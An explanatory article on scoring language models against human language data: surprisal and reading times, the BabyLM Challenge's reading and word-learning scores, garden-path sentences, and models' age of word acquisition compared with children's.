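# How language models are scored against human language data: reading times, age of acquisition, invented-word inflection and word unscrambling

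## What is compared when a language model is scored against people?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large language models. Researchers usually score these models by counting right answers, but a smaller set of tests compares them with people. These tests check whether readers slow down at words to which the model gives a low probability, and whether a model in training learns words in roughly the order that children do. They also check whether the model favours the past tense that most people would choose for an invented verb such as "veed", and whether people also fail to unscramble the jumbled words that the model fails on.

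Cognitive scientists are interested in these comparisons because they would like a working model of human language that they can take apart and experiment on. Engineers want to know how children learn language from so much less of it than today's large models are trained on.

### Tokens and surprisal

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Dog" is usually one token, while an unfamiliar word may be split into three or four. Human data are mostly recorded word by word, so researchers multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens to get the probability of the whole word. If a model gives the first half of a word a probability of 1/4, and the second half a probability of 1/2 given the first, the whole word has a probability of 1/8.

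Next-word models, which include OpenAI's GPT family, estimate each token from the tokens before it. The term "language model" originally covered only models of this kind, as Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bigger is not always better*. Masked models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, estimate a hidden token from the text on both sides. The difference matters for comparisons with readers because someone reading from left to right has only the earlier words to go on, as a next-word model does, whereas a masked model also uses the words to the right. Masked models also do not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so researchers hide each word in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the true words. This total is called the pseudo-log-likelihood.

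Most comparisons start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word that the model treats as certain has 0. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the surprisals of the two half-words above, 2 bits and 1 bit, add up to the same 3 bits for the word. Some papers use the natural logarithm instead, which rescales every value by the same factor and doesn't change any correlation.

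Garden path sentences lead the reader into a wrong analysis and then force a correction. For one such construction, *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) cites a measurement in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the correcting words a surprisal about 4 bits higher than in an unambiguous version of the sentence, which means it assigned them about one-sixteenth the probability.

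### Correlation and explained variance

Suppose three words have surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and people take 210, 210 and 240 milliseconds to read them. Pearson's correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely such pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Take each word's distance from the average surprisal (−1, 0, 1) and from the average reading time (−10, −10, 20), multiply the two for each word, and add up the products. That gives 30. Then divide by the largest value this sum could have reached, given how spread out the numbers are:

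$$r = \frac{10 + 0 + 20}{\sqrt{2 \times 600}} \approx 0.87$$

(The 2 and the 600 are the sums of the squared distances.) The coefficient always lies between −1 and 1, and zero means no straight-line relation. If the three words had taken 240, 210 and 210 milliseconds, *r* would be −0.87, because people would be slowest on the word that was easiest for the model to predict. A negative score, unlike zero, means that the model's ordering runs opposite to the human one.

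Explained variance expresses the same relation as a share of the variation in the real times. The best straight line through the original three points predicts 205, 220 and 235 milliseconds. The squared distances of the real times from their average add up to 600, and those from the line's predictions add up to 150. The line therefore accounts for 450 of the 600, or 75 per cent. With a single predictor this share, R², is *r* squared, so a correlation of −0.87 gives 75 per cent too.

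Real tests need one more step. Long words take longer to read, and so do rare ones, and rare words also tend to have high surprisal. A raw correlation would credit the model with effects that a ruler and a frequency list could produce. The reading score of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest for small models described below, therefore counts only what surprisal adds to such controls. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the formula. If the controls alone explain a share $R_0^2$ of the variance, and the controls plus surprisal explain $R_1^2$, the score is

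$$\frac{R_1^2 - R_0^2}{1 - R_0^2}$$

In their example, the share of variation explained rises from 20 to 24 per cent. The model has explained 0.04 of the remaining 0.80, which is 0.05, or 5 on a scale of 100. A score of 5 can be a respectable result here. Adding a predictor cannot worsen the fit to the data used for fitting, so a score computed that way does not fall below zero. BabyLM's score for word learning can be negative because it is a Pearson correlation.

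### Three kinds of human data

Human language data come in different units, none of them bits, so researchers have to propose how a quantity inside the model relates to one measured in people. Psycholinguists call this proposal a linking hypothesis.

**Processing data** measure how long people take to read. In a self-paced reading experiment, participants press a button to see each new word, and the computer records the time between presses. In an eye-tracking experiment, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. According to surprisal theory, the usual linking hypothesis, the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. Word-unscrambling experiments are similar because they also measure how hard an item is for people, but the item is a puzzle instead of a sentence.

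**Learning data** record when children know a word. BabyLM takes them from Wordbank, a database of children's vocabularies based largely on parents' reports. A model has no age in months, so researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, track each word's surprisal across them, and note when it has dropped. The comparison can only be about order, meaning whether the words children learn early are also the ones the model learns early.

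**Generalisation data** record what people do with words they cannot have memorised. Participants see an invented ("nonce") word and supply or choose a form of it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such tests. One asks whether an invented verb's past tense is "ved", "veeded" or "vode", and the other asks whether the invented adjective "cormasive" yields "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity". Neither question has a correct answer, so the organisers correlated the distribution of participants' preferences with the model's probabilities. A model does well if it favours the forms that people favoured, in similar proportions.

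### Reading off probabilities and prompting

Researchers can get a judgement from a model either by reading the probabilities it computes or by prompting it, which means asking it a question in ordinary language and taking its reply.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates the difference between reading off a model's probabilities and prompting it, using the fragment "The keys to the cabinet". Reading off probabilities means giving the model the fragment and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Prompting means putting the same fragment inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that followed the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but the six models in the study did not. Reading off probabilities nearly always gave results as good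 as prompting or better, and the two methods' results differed more as the prompt became less like plain next-word prediction. A model can therefore fail a prompted grammar test even when it gives the right form a higher probability.

Those models are old now, but *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, November 2026) found the same kind of problem in newer ones. The study tested 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one element and only one of which is correct. It first compared the total log-probability each model gave to the two sentences. It then showed each model both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked which was correct, then asked again with the order swapped. Ten of the 19 models picked the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, while random guessing would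 give about 50 per cent. These models nearly always chose the same letter, whichever sentence it labelled.

The three researchers go a little too far in concluding that prompted accuracy in such models reflects a preference for a position and not knowledge of grammar. One 12-billion-parameter model, gemma-3-12b-pt, was consistent on only 19 per cent of pairs and still reached a prompted accuracy of 0.846, the third highest in the study. The accuracy figure averages the model's margin over both orders, which cancels out a constant preference for one letter. Some grammatical signal probably remains despite the bias, though asking the question in only one order would not reveal it. Three of the four models that answered consistently showed no significant difference between the two methods, so the gap that Hu and Levy found seems to shrink when a model can follow the question.

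Adding up log-probabilities penalises a sentence that the tokenizer has split into more pieces. On one Ukrainian construction, the special form of a name used to address someone, average accuracy was 0.153 with summed log-probabilities and 0.323 when the sums were divided by the number of tokens. Both figures are far below chance. Invented words raise the same problem, because a tokenizer is likely to break them up.

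The two methods also work on different models. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that hides their probabilities, so they can only be prompted. Prompting is unreliable for very small models. Charpentier and colleagues looked into prompting BabyLM entries and concluded that training on so little text does not give a model a robust ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

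### When the accurate answer is not the human one

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Did the man hunt the deer?

Most people answer yes, but "the deer" is the subject of "ran", and the man may have been hunting anything. Strictly, the answer is "not necessarily", and researchers count "no" as correct. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) showed English speakers sentences of this sort and some easier variants one word at a time, at half a second per word, and then gave them five seconds to answer. Participants were right 95.4 per cent of the time on simple questions ("Did the deer run into the woods?") and 37.0 per cent of the time on the misleading ones. The same team's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), reports 13.3 per cent accuracy on the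 misleading questions for the hardest version, in which the sentence has the garden path order and the deer is a plausible thing to hunt.

The follow-up also gave these items to 31 language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 32 per cent correctly at its low reasoning setting and 87 per cent at its high one. It is valid to rank the high setting above the low one for accuracy and below it for human-likeness, since the human figure was 13 per cent.

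The human score depends on the test conditions. Participants could not look back at the sentence, and a late answer counted as wrong, while the models had access to the whole text. With unlimited time, people would presumably score higher, which would raise the target for the models.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Many of the scores in this field come from the BabyLM Challenge, launched in 2023. Teams train language models from scratch on a limited number of words, and the organisers run every entry through the same tests. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The Strict track allows at most 100 million words of training text, and the Strict-Small track at most 10 million. A new multilingual track mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. The limits count words separated by spaces rather than tokens, because token counts depend on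 the tokenizer.

The argument for limits of this size is based on an estimate of how many words children hear. Wilcox and colleagues, several of whom organise the challenge, estimate 3 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 84 million by a child's twelfth birthday. The limit of 100 million words is therefore generous, and the limit of 10 million equals roughly one and a half to three and a half years of listening. Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times the larger limit.

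One old argument in linguistics holds that the sentences children hear are compatible with many different grammars, yet children settle on the right one, so they must be born with some knowledge of what grammars look like. A neural network with no built-in grammar could undercut this argument by learning a grammatical rule from the same evidence children get. But the demonstration fails if the network had thousands of times more examples than any child, or if its training text included linguistics papers that discuss the test sentences. Wilcox and colleagues note that a success would show only that a learner *can* get the rule from the data, not that children do.

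Early editions placed no limit on repetition, and the 2023 winner made hundreds of passes over its corpus. The organisers judged that this was unlike any child's experience and favoured teams with more computing power. Since 2025 they have capped the total number of training words, counting repeats, at 100 million for Strict-Small and 1 billion for Strict, which allows ten passes over the full corpus. Teams must also submit checkpoints every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million and, in Strict, every 100 million up to 1 billion. That makes 19 checkpoints in Strict-Small and 28 in Strict. The word-learning test needs them to compare a model's learning curve with a child's.

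The 2026 evaluation of the English tracks has nine parts. Seven measure accuracy on language tasks, and the other two, reading times and word learning, make up the human-likeness score. The invented-word tests were part of the 2025 edition.

A "human-sized" corpus resembles human language input more in quantity than in kind. In the official Strict corpus, about 28 million words are speech addressed to children, and most of the rest is film subtitles, children's stories from Project Gutenberg and Simple English Wikipedia. The model gets all of it as text already divided into words, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. But children can point at things, ask questions and get answers, which a model cannot do in ordinary training.

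## Do words that surprise a model slow human readers down?

The reading test in the BabyLM Challenge relies on surprisal theory, which predicts that each extra bit of surprisal adds the same number of milliseconds to reading time, whether the word is fairly predictable or very unlikely. This prediction fits reading times for ordinary prose well. However, past a certain point, better language models predict reading times less accurately, and standard models greatly underestimate how much garden path sentences slow readers down.

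### Why effort might grow with surprisal

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trace surprisal theory to John Hale, who proposed it in 2001, and Roger Levy, who generalised it in 2008. Because surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, the predicted difference in reading time between two words depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Words with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0099 should differ in reading time by as much as words with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, since each pair differs by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits.

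Levy's argument for the logarithm starts from a reader who is partway through a sentence and has several analyses of it in mind. Suppose there are three, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each one settles what the next word will be. The next word arrives, and it rules out the analysis that had a probability of 1/2. The word's own probability was therefore 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, a surprisal of 1 bit. The two surviving analyses now rise from 1/4 to 1/2 each. Statisticians measure the size of such a revision with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each surviving analysis, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weight that by the new probability, and add up the results:

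$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The two answers agree for any starting probabilities. When a word rules out some analyses, the probability of each remaining one is multiplied by 1/P(word), so the size of the revision is always −log P(word). Levy then assumed that if the brain stores these probabilities as levels of neural activity, a bigger revision is a bigger physical change and takes more work. Unlike Hale's version, Levy's doesn't need an explicit grammar, so researchers can test it with a neural network that has no grammar written into it.

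The theory, however, is about the reader's own probabilities, which nobody can observe. The traditional substitute is the cloze task, in which participants see the start of a sentence and write the next word. If 20 out of 80 people write "dog", "dog" has a cloze probability of 1/4. This method works for likely words but not for unlikely ones. A word that one person in a thousand would write has only about an 8 per cent chance of turning up among 80 answers, yet the theory's most distinctive predictions are about such words.

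According to *Clozing the Gap* (2026), recent experiments have generally found that language model surprisal predicts comprehension difficulty better than cloze surprisal, and some researchers have proposed dropping the cloze task. The paper opposes this because a model has learned from billions of examples and has perfect access to the text before each word, unlike any human reader. Language models also give every word a probability, however small, so model surprisal could predict difficulty better simply because it distinguishes more finely among unlikely words, even if models don't predict words as people do.

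### Timing readers

In self-paced reading, people press a key in a quick rhythm, and their key presses lag behind their comprehension, so a hard word often delays the key press for the next word or the one after. Psycholinguists call this spillover and usually account for it by adding the length, frequency and surprisal of the previous one or two words to the regression.

Eye tracking lets people read normally and gives several reading times for each word. First fixation duration is the length of the first look. First-pass duration adds any further looks before the eyes leave the word. Go-past time runs from the first look until the eyes move past the word to the right, so it includes any rereading of earlier words.

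Self-paced reading is noisier than eye tracking. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports on large language models fine-tuned (trained further) to output reading times directly. Their predictions explained close to 60 per cent of the variation in eye-tracking data even late in a sentence, but for self-paced reading the figure dropped to nearly zero beyond about the 25th word. Some of that drop may come from the training data, which contained fewer late words, but some probably reflects the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much readers differ from one another.

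### The evidence from ordinary prose

Yoshida and colleagues credit much of the support for surprisal theory to a 2013 study by Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy and a 2024 study by Cory Shain and colleagues. Smith and Levy found that reading time rises roughly in a straight line with surprisal. Their self-paced reading data come from 35 people reading 35 passages of written American English, which contain 449 sentences. Shain and colleagues also found a logarithmic effect of predictability, and in their data model surprisal predicted reading times better than cloze probability did.

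Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve relating surprisal to reading time. Some have found that reading time follows cloze probability itself rather than its logarithm, while others have found that effort rises faster than surprisal. The predictions of these accounts differ most for very unlikely words, whose probabilities the cloze task measures least accurately.

A word's overall frequency, regardless of context, often predicts reading time even after controlling for model surprisal, although a language model's probabilities should already reflect frequency. Some analyses attribute much of the apparent effect of surprisal to frequency alone.

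### How BabyLM computes its reading score

BabyLM takes its reading data from a database that Andrea de Varda, Marco Marelli and Simona Amenta compiled for 205 English sentences (Meyer 2026, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*). The sentences are 5 to 15 words long and contain 1,726 words in total. They come from a set of 361 sentences from three unpublished novels on an online fiction platform, for which an earlier team had recorded self-paced reading times and eye movements. De Varda, Marelli and Amenta added cloze probabilities, surprisals from several language models, and ratings from 1 to 5 of how strongly people expected each word.

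Those ratings were the best predictors of both self-paced reading times and eye movements when the analysis allowed for spillover. Model surprisal predicted eye movements particularly well when the analysis did not allow for spillover. So on the sentences that BabyLM uses, people's answers to a simple question could predict reading better than surprisal from GPT-2 or from a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

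The reading score, on which a rise in explained variation from 20 to 24 per cent counts as 5, is closely related to the partial correlation, which is easier to picture. The partial correlation is the correlation between reading times and surprisals after everything that the controls can predict has been removed from both. When surprisal enters the regression as a single predictor, the score is the square of the partial correlation, so a score of 5, or 0.05, corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.22.

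This matters for comparing editions of the challenge, because Charpentier and colleagues describe the 2025 reading task as a plain correlation between a word's surprisal and the time people spent reading it. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) instead describes it as a correlation between cloze probabilities and predictability ratings from reading experiments. That can't be right as written, because those experiments measured reading times, not ratings.

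The 2025 and 2026 editions very probably computed the same kind of gain, although the 2025 findings give no formula and the controls may have differed. The published numbers fit the 2026 formula much better than a plain correlation. The 2025 organisers plotted reading scores on axes from 0 to about 0.08, and the 2026 scores lie in the same range once divided by 100. A plain correlation of 0.08 would mean that surprisal explained about 0.6 per cent of the variation in reading times, before any controls. In 2026 the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, with much the same training data, explained 6.9 per cent of the variation left after the controls. Choshen and colleagues also announced that the 2026 evaluation would build on the 2025 code.

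Yang and colleagues reproduce the scores of ten entries from the Strict-Small leaderboard of September 2026. Their reading scores ranged from 1.84 to 8.20, which correspond to partial correlations of about 0.14 and 0.29. Reading scores were barely related to accuracy, as the entries with the lowest and highest reading scores averaged 52.85 and 53.15 on the seven language tasks.

Meyer's experiments show a sharper split. Meyer built two models that learn how to cut words into pieces during training, instead of using a fixed tokenizer, and compared them with ordinary models of the same design. BLiMP, in the table below, is the challenge's main grammar test. It uses English minimal pairs, and random guessing scores 50.

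| Model in Meyer's comparison | BLiMP, Strict | Reading, Strict | BLiMP, Strict-Small | Reading, Strict-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (fixed tokenizer) | 74.73 | 6.93 | 65.23 | 5.63 |
| SubSegGPT (learned pieces) | 78.22 | 1.56 | 68.80 | 2.21 |
| DeBERTa (fixed tokenizer) | 73.95 | 4.76 | 63.78 | 4.17 |
| SubSegDeBERTa (learned pieces) | 78.22 | 2.47 | 64.68 | 2.22 |

In all four comparisons, learning the pieces raised the grammar score and cut the reading score by 47 to 77 per cent. DeBERTa and SubSegDeBERTa are masked models, so to give them a surprisal comparable to a reader's, the pipeline hides the target word and cuts off the sentence after it. It then adds three more hidden positions at the end so that the model doesn't have to treat the target as the last word. This workaround can't be the main reason for the low scores, because SubSegGPT, a next-word model, scored lowest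 in both tracks.

More training does not reliably raise the reading score either. Charpentier and colleagues tracked the 2025 entries across their checkpoints and found that grammar scores rose with the number of training words, but reading scores were not strongly related to it.

### When better models predict readers worse

Earlier studies suggested that the better a model was at predicting text, the better its surprisals predicted reading times. In 2018 Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell reported that this relationship was linear. Researchers later trained models from scratch on small and medium-sized datasets in 13 languages and compared them with eye-tracking data. In 11 of the languages, better models again predicted reading times better.

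In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that surprisals from larger models fit reading times worse than those from smaller ones, even though the larger models had lower perplexity. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It equals 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A model with an average surprisal of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Yoshida and colleagues note that several other teams have since found the same reversal.

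Steuer, Mosbach and Klakow (2023), in *Large GPT-like Models are Bad Babies*, looked for the reversal in models trained on a child-sized amount of data. They trained 24 next-word models on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, varying only network width and the number of layers, from 1 to 24. They computed each model's surprisals for the Natural Stories corpus, which has self-paced reading times for ten stories. They measured fit by how much adding surprisal to a regression on word length, frequency and position raised the probability of the recorded times.

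The correlation between perplexity and fit was ρ = 0.48. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation computed on rankings, so it measures how well two orderings agree. Higher perplexity means worse prediction, so the models that predicted text less well tended to fit reading times better, and the second-smallest model fit best. On BLiMP the correlation with perplexity was −0.98, so grammar scores rose very consistently as text prediction improved. The paper also reports a negative correlation between reading fit and model size but prints it as −51.39. A correlation can't be below −1, so the intended figure is presumably −0.51.

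The correlation across the 24 models is moderate (ρ = 0.48), with many exceptions. The regression also left out the properties of preceding words. In self-paced reading, a word's effect can spill over onto the words after it, so the analysis may have missed some of the effect of surprisal. The result does show that the reversal can appear among models all trained on the same limited text, which means it doesn't require web-scale data.

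Model size and amount of training seem to have separate effects. Steuer and colleagues cite Oh and Schuler's finding that models trained on 300 billion tokens, across a wide range of sizes, fit human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens and less well after that. Every entry under BabyLM's strictest limits stays below 2 billion tokens, even counting repeated passes over the data. This may be why more training data can still help at BabyLM's scale while a bigger network doesn't.

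### Memorised words, too much context and the wrong layer

One proposed cause is that large models predict rare words too well. After enough training, a model can use context to give a high probability to an uncommon name or technical term, while most readers can't predict the word and slow down. If this is the cause, large models should underestimate reading times, particularly for rare words, as Oh and Schuler have reported.

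A simpler explanation, that the experimental texts were in the models' training data, looks like a poor one. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two training datasets for stretches of text from five reading-time corpora and found relatively little overlap. A second study reproduced the negative relationship. General knowledge of rare words is still a possible explanation, because a model can acquire it without being trained on the test texts.

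Others blame the amount of context that models can use. A reader's memory for exact wording fades within seconds, while a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT and BERT, can use every earlier word in its window. Steuer and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues, who shortened the context available to GPT-2 and found that its fit to eye-tracking data improved. The version that used only the preceding word fit best.

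That result is a little worrying for surprisal theory. A model limited to one previous word captures almost nothing about sentence structure, so its success may mean that much of the variation in reading times reflects local word associations and little of it reflects deeper prediction. The garden path results below support the same interpretation.

Researchers have more recently replied that large models contain a human-like signal in their internal layers. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally calculate surprisals from the last one. But they can also convert the state of an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Surprisals calculated this way from larger models matched human data at least as well as surprisals from smaller models. Earlier layers fit fast responses, such as first-pass reading and self-paced reading,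 while later layers fit slower ones, such as the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word.

On this view, the reversal is specific to the final layer and is weak evidence about large models as a whole. But a larger model has more layers to choose from, so its best layer is more likely to match any given dataset by chance.

*Probing for Reading Times* used regression to predict eye-tracking times from the internal state of each layer, rather than from surprisal, in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. The early layers predicted first fixation and gaze duration better than surprisal did. For total reading time, which includes rereading, surprisal remained competitive. An internal state consists of hundreds of numbers or more, so it gives the regression far more information than a single surprisal value does. Early layers also carry information about the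 word itself, such as its identity and form, which most affects the quickest eye movements. The finding is good evidence that reading has stages, but weaker evidence that a model passes through the same ones.

### Giving a model a fading memory

If perfect memory makes a model unlike a human reader, researchers can test this by making its memory fade. Psychologists have another reason to try this, which is that limited memory may help learning. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained simple neural networks on a toy language and found that they learned its grammar better when he limited their memory at first. Many researchers have since argued that forgetting the exact words helps a learner pick up the patterns behind them.

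Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested both ideas in small transformers that they trained on BabyLM data. A transformer predicts each token by attention, which means that it assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them accordingly. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied each weight by a retention factor that depends on the distance *d* between the two tokens. Up to a buffer size *E* the factor is 1, so the most recent tokens are unaffected. Beyond that it is

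$$B(d) = 1 - \left(\frac{d - E + 1}{n - E}\right)^{\frac{1}{e\alpha}}$$

where *n* is the length of the context window, *e* is about 2.718 and α sets how steeply memory fades. Take a buffer of 5 tokens, a window of 105 and an α of 2. A token 5 places back keeps about 57 per cent of its weight, a token 14 places back keeps 35 per cent, and a token 54 places back keeps 12 per cent.

They trained models in pairs, one with fading memory and one without. Both models in a pair started with the same weights and saw the training text in the same order, so any difference between them came from the memory.

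Fading memory made the models worse at predicting text when they had no buffer, and stronger fading made them worse still. When a buffer kept the last three to seven words intact, fading memory improved their predictions consistently across runs, and their accuracy on BLiMP rose too. Elman's idea therefore held in a modern network with such a buffer.

However, Thamma and Heilbron found that the models with fading memory predicted human reading times less well than the models with perfect memory. They tested the models on Natural Stories and the Dundee corpus, which has eye-tracking data from ten people who read 20 newspaper articles. Their regression controlled for the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, so it avoided the spillover problem in the 2023 study.

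The usual explanations did not account for this loss of fit. If the improved models had memorised rare words, their errors should have grown mainly on those words, as Oh and Schuler found for very large models. Thamma and Heilbron divided the words into five frequency bands and found that this pattern did not explain the loss. The result is also hard to reconcile with the context explanation, which implies that a model with less access to distant words should match human reading more closely.

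It doesn't refute that explanation, however. These models had about 14 million parameters, and the main experiments used 10 million words of text, far below the scale at which very large models begin to match reading times less well. Distant context may therefore not have made these models differ from readers in the first place. Other teams have had more success giving models a preference for recent words. Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli added a small one to GPT-2 after training and tuned it to reading times, which improved the fit. Another group improved the fit by building a different kind of preference into training. Whether forgetting makes a model's behavior more like a human reader's seems to depend on how the forgetting works and when it starts.

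### Misleading sentences

Garden path sentences are the hardest case for surprisal theory. Readers of "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" first take "fed" as the main verb and then get stuck at "remained", which doesn't happen with "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". According to the theory, people slow down because "remained" is very unlikely on the first reading and so has high surprisal.

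Surprisal correctly predicts that readers slow down on misleading sentences, but it greatly underestimates how much. To test this, researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then multiply that by the extra surprisal in the misleading version of a sentence. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues in which this method predicted only a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown in self-paced reading.

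Yoshida and colleagues reanalysed the same dataset, which covers three kinds of garden path sentence and has reading times from 220 to 440 readers per sentence. At the word after the critical one, where spillover makes the slowdown easy to detect, GPT-2 small predicted 7 per cent of the human slowdown for sentences like the one about the lamb. For two milder constructions it predicted 19 and 15 per cent. Larger versions of GPT-2 did worse.

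Many psycholinguists conclude that something besides prediction must be involved, such as an effortful process of discarding the first analysis and building another. But the failure could also arise because the theory is about the reader's probabilities, and GPT-2's may be different. For a reader, "remained" may be far less likely than the probability GPT-2 assigns it.

To test whether any language model could produce the right surprisals, Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on reading times, adjusting its probabilities to bring the times predicted from surprisal closer to the recorded ones. They also had to penalise changes in the estimated reading time added per bit of surprisal. Without that penalty, fine-tuning lowered surprisal on the ordinary words, which raised the estimated time per bit and inflated the predicted slowdown without making the critical word any less likely.

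The team always tested the model on sentences it had not trained on, with different critical words and different ambiguous verbs. After this training, GPT-2 small predicted 73 per cent of the slowdown for sentences like the one about the lamb, and 83 and 73 per cent for the other two constructions. Its fit to reading times for ordinary prose also improved. Training on the lamb type alone improved its predictions for the other two as well. For one of them, the predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 milliseconds, 19 per cent of the human effect, to 51.5 milliseconds, about the full effect.

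To check whether the method would fit just any effect, the researchers tried it on a difficulty that most psycholinguists attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Surprisal predicts the opposite, because the extra words before the verb make it easier to guess. Fine-tuning captured at most 22 per cent of the effect, and in most cases it worsened the fit to ordinary prose.

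GPT-2 small became better at predicting reading times but markedly worse at predicting words, with its perplexity on Natural Stories rising from 53 to 80. Its new probabilities no longer estimate how often words occur. The experiment shows that a set of probabilities with the required properties exists, which weakens the argument that garden paths rule out surprisal theory, but it does not show that readers have those probabilities.

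Yoshida and colleagues conclude from their result that reading experiments may be unable to refute the theory if researchers can train a model however they like, because they may always be able to construct probabilities that fit the data. One remedy they suggest is to restrict the training, for instance to only as much natural text as a person might encounter, as BabyLM does. The fine-tuned GPT-2 might fail that condition, since it learned from reading times.

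The other remedy is to take the theory's claims about the mind literally and look for evidence in the brain that readers hold several competing analyses at once, each with a probability. That would put surprisal theory in direct conflict with the rebuilding account, because a reader who already has the correct analysis in mind, even at a low probability, doesn't need to build it after reaching "remained".

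## Do models learn words in the order children learn them?

Models mostly do not learn words in the order children do. A language model in training learns "the", "of" and "with" early and "kitty" and "yum" late, while children say "yum" among their first words and "which" among their last. How often a word occurs almost fully determines when a model learns it, which is far from true of children. The BabyLM Challenge scores its entries on this comparison, and most of the recent ones have scored exactly zero, which can mean several different things.

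### Dating a child's words

Researchers can't test a toddler on hundreds of words, so they ask the parents, usually with the MacArthur–Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. The Wordbank database pools the completed forms, and BabyLM takes its data on children's word learning from it.

A single form shows which words one child was saying at one age. Forms from many children give the share who say "dog" at 16 months, at 17 months and so on. Researchers usually fit a logistic curve to these shares, which rises with age in an S shape:

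$$P(\text{says the word}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \times \text{age})}}$$

The word's age of acquisition (AoA) is the age at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. That happens when *a* + *b* × age equals zero, so the AoA is −*a*/*b*. For example, with *a* = −6 and *b* = 0.3 per month, the AoA is 20 months. Some studies skip the curve and use the first month in which at least half the children say the word.

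An AoA therefore describes a group. In the example, half of all 20-month-olds don't yet say the word, and some have been saying it for months. It also dates speech, and children usually understand a word before they say it. (Adults' guesses about when they learned a word are a separate measure, the AoA rating.)

### Giving a model an age of acquisition

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, developed the method that BabyLM later adopted for estimating when a model learns each word from its training checkpoints. They trained four networks from scratch on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers, in the styles of GPT-2 and BERT, and two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The GPT-2-style model and one LSTM predicted each word from the words before it, while the other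 two used the text on both sides.

For each word on the CDI that their tokenizer left in one piece, 611 out of 651, they did the following:

1. They found up to 512 occurrences of the word in text that the model had not trained on, and averaged its surprisal over them.
2. They repeated this at about 200 points in training, most of them early on, which gave the word a learning curve.
3. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the points.
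4. They set a cutoff halfway between the word's surprisal under random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model ever reached for it.
5. They took the training step at which the sigmoid crossed the cutoff, on a logarithmic scale, as the word's AoA.

For the word "for" in one of the LSTMs, random guessing gives a surprisal of 14.9 bits, equivalent to a uniform choice among about 30,000 tokens. The model's best value was 4.4 bits. The cutoff is the midpoint, 9.65 bits, so the model counts as having learned "for" once it gives the word a probability of about 1 in 800 where it occurs.

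The halfway mark is based on the 50 per cent in the children's definition, but it measures how far a model has come towards its own best performance on a word, not how many children have learned the word. Even a word that the model never predicts well therefore gets an AoA.

The midpoint of the sigmoid would have been simpler to use, but it can give a badly wrong age of acquisition. For the word "for", the best-fitting sigmoid had its upper end at 156,753.5 bits, because the real learning curve matched only a small stretch of the S. Its midpoint fell at −9.6 on the logarithmic scale, a tiny fraction of the first training step. The halfway cutoff gave Chang and Bergen sensible ages, and moving it in steps of 10 per cent changed almost none of their conclusions about which kinds of word models learn early.

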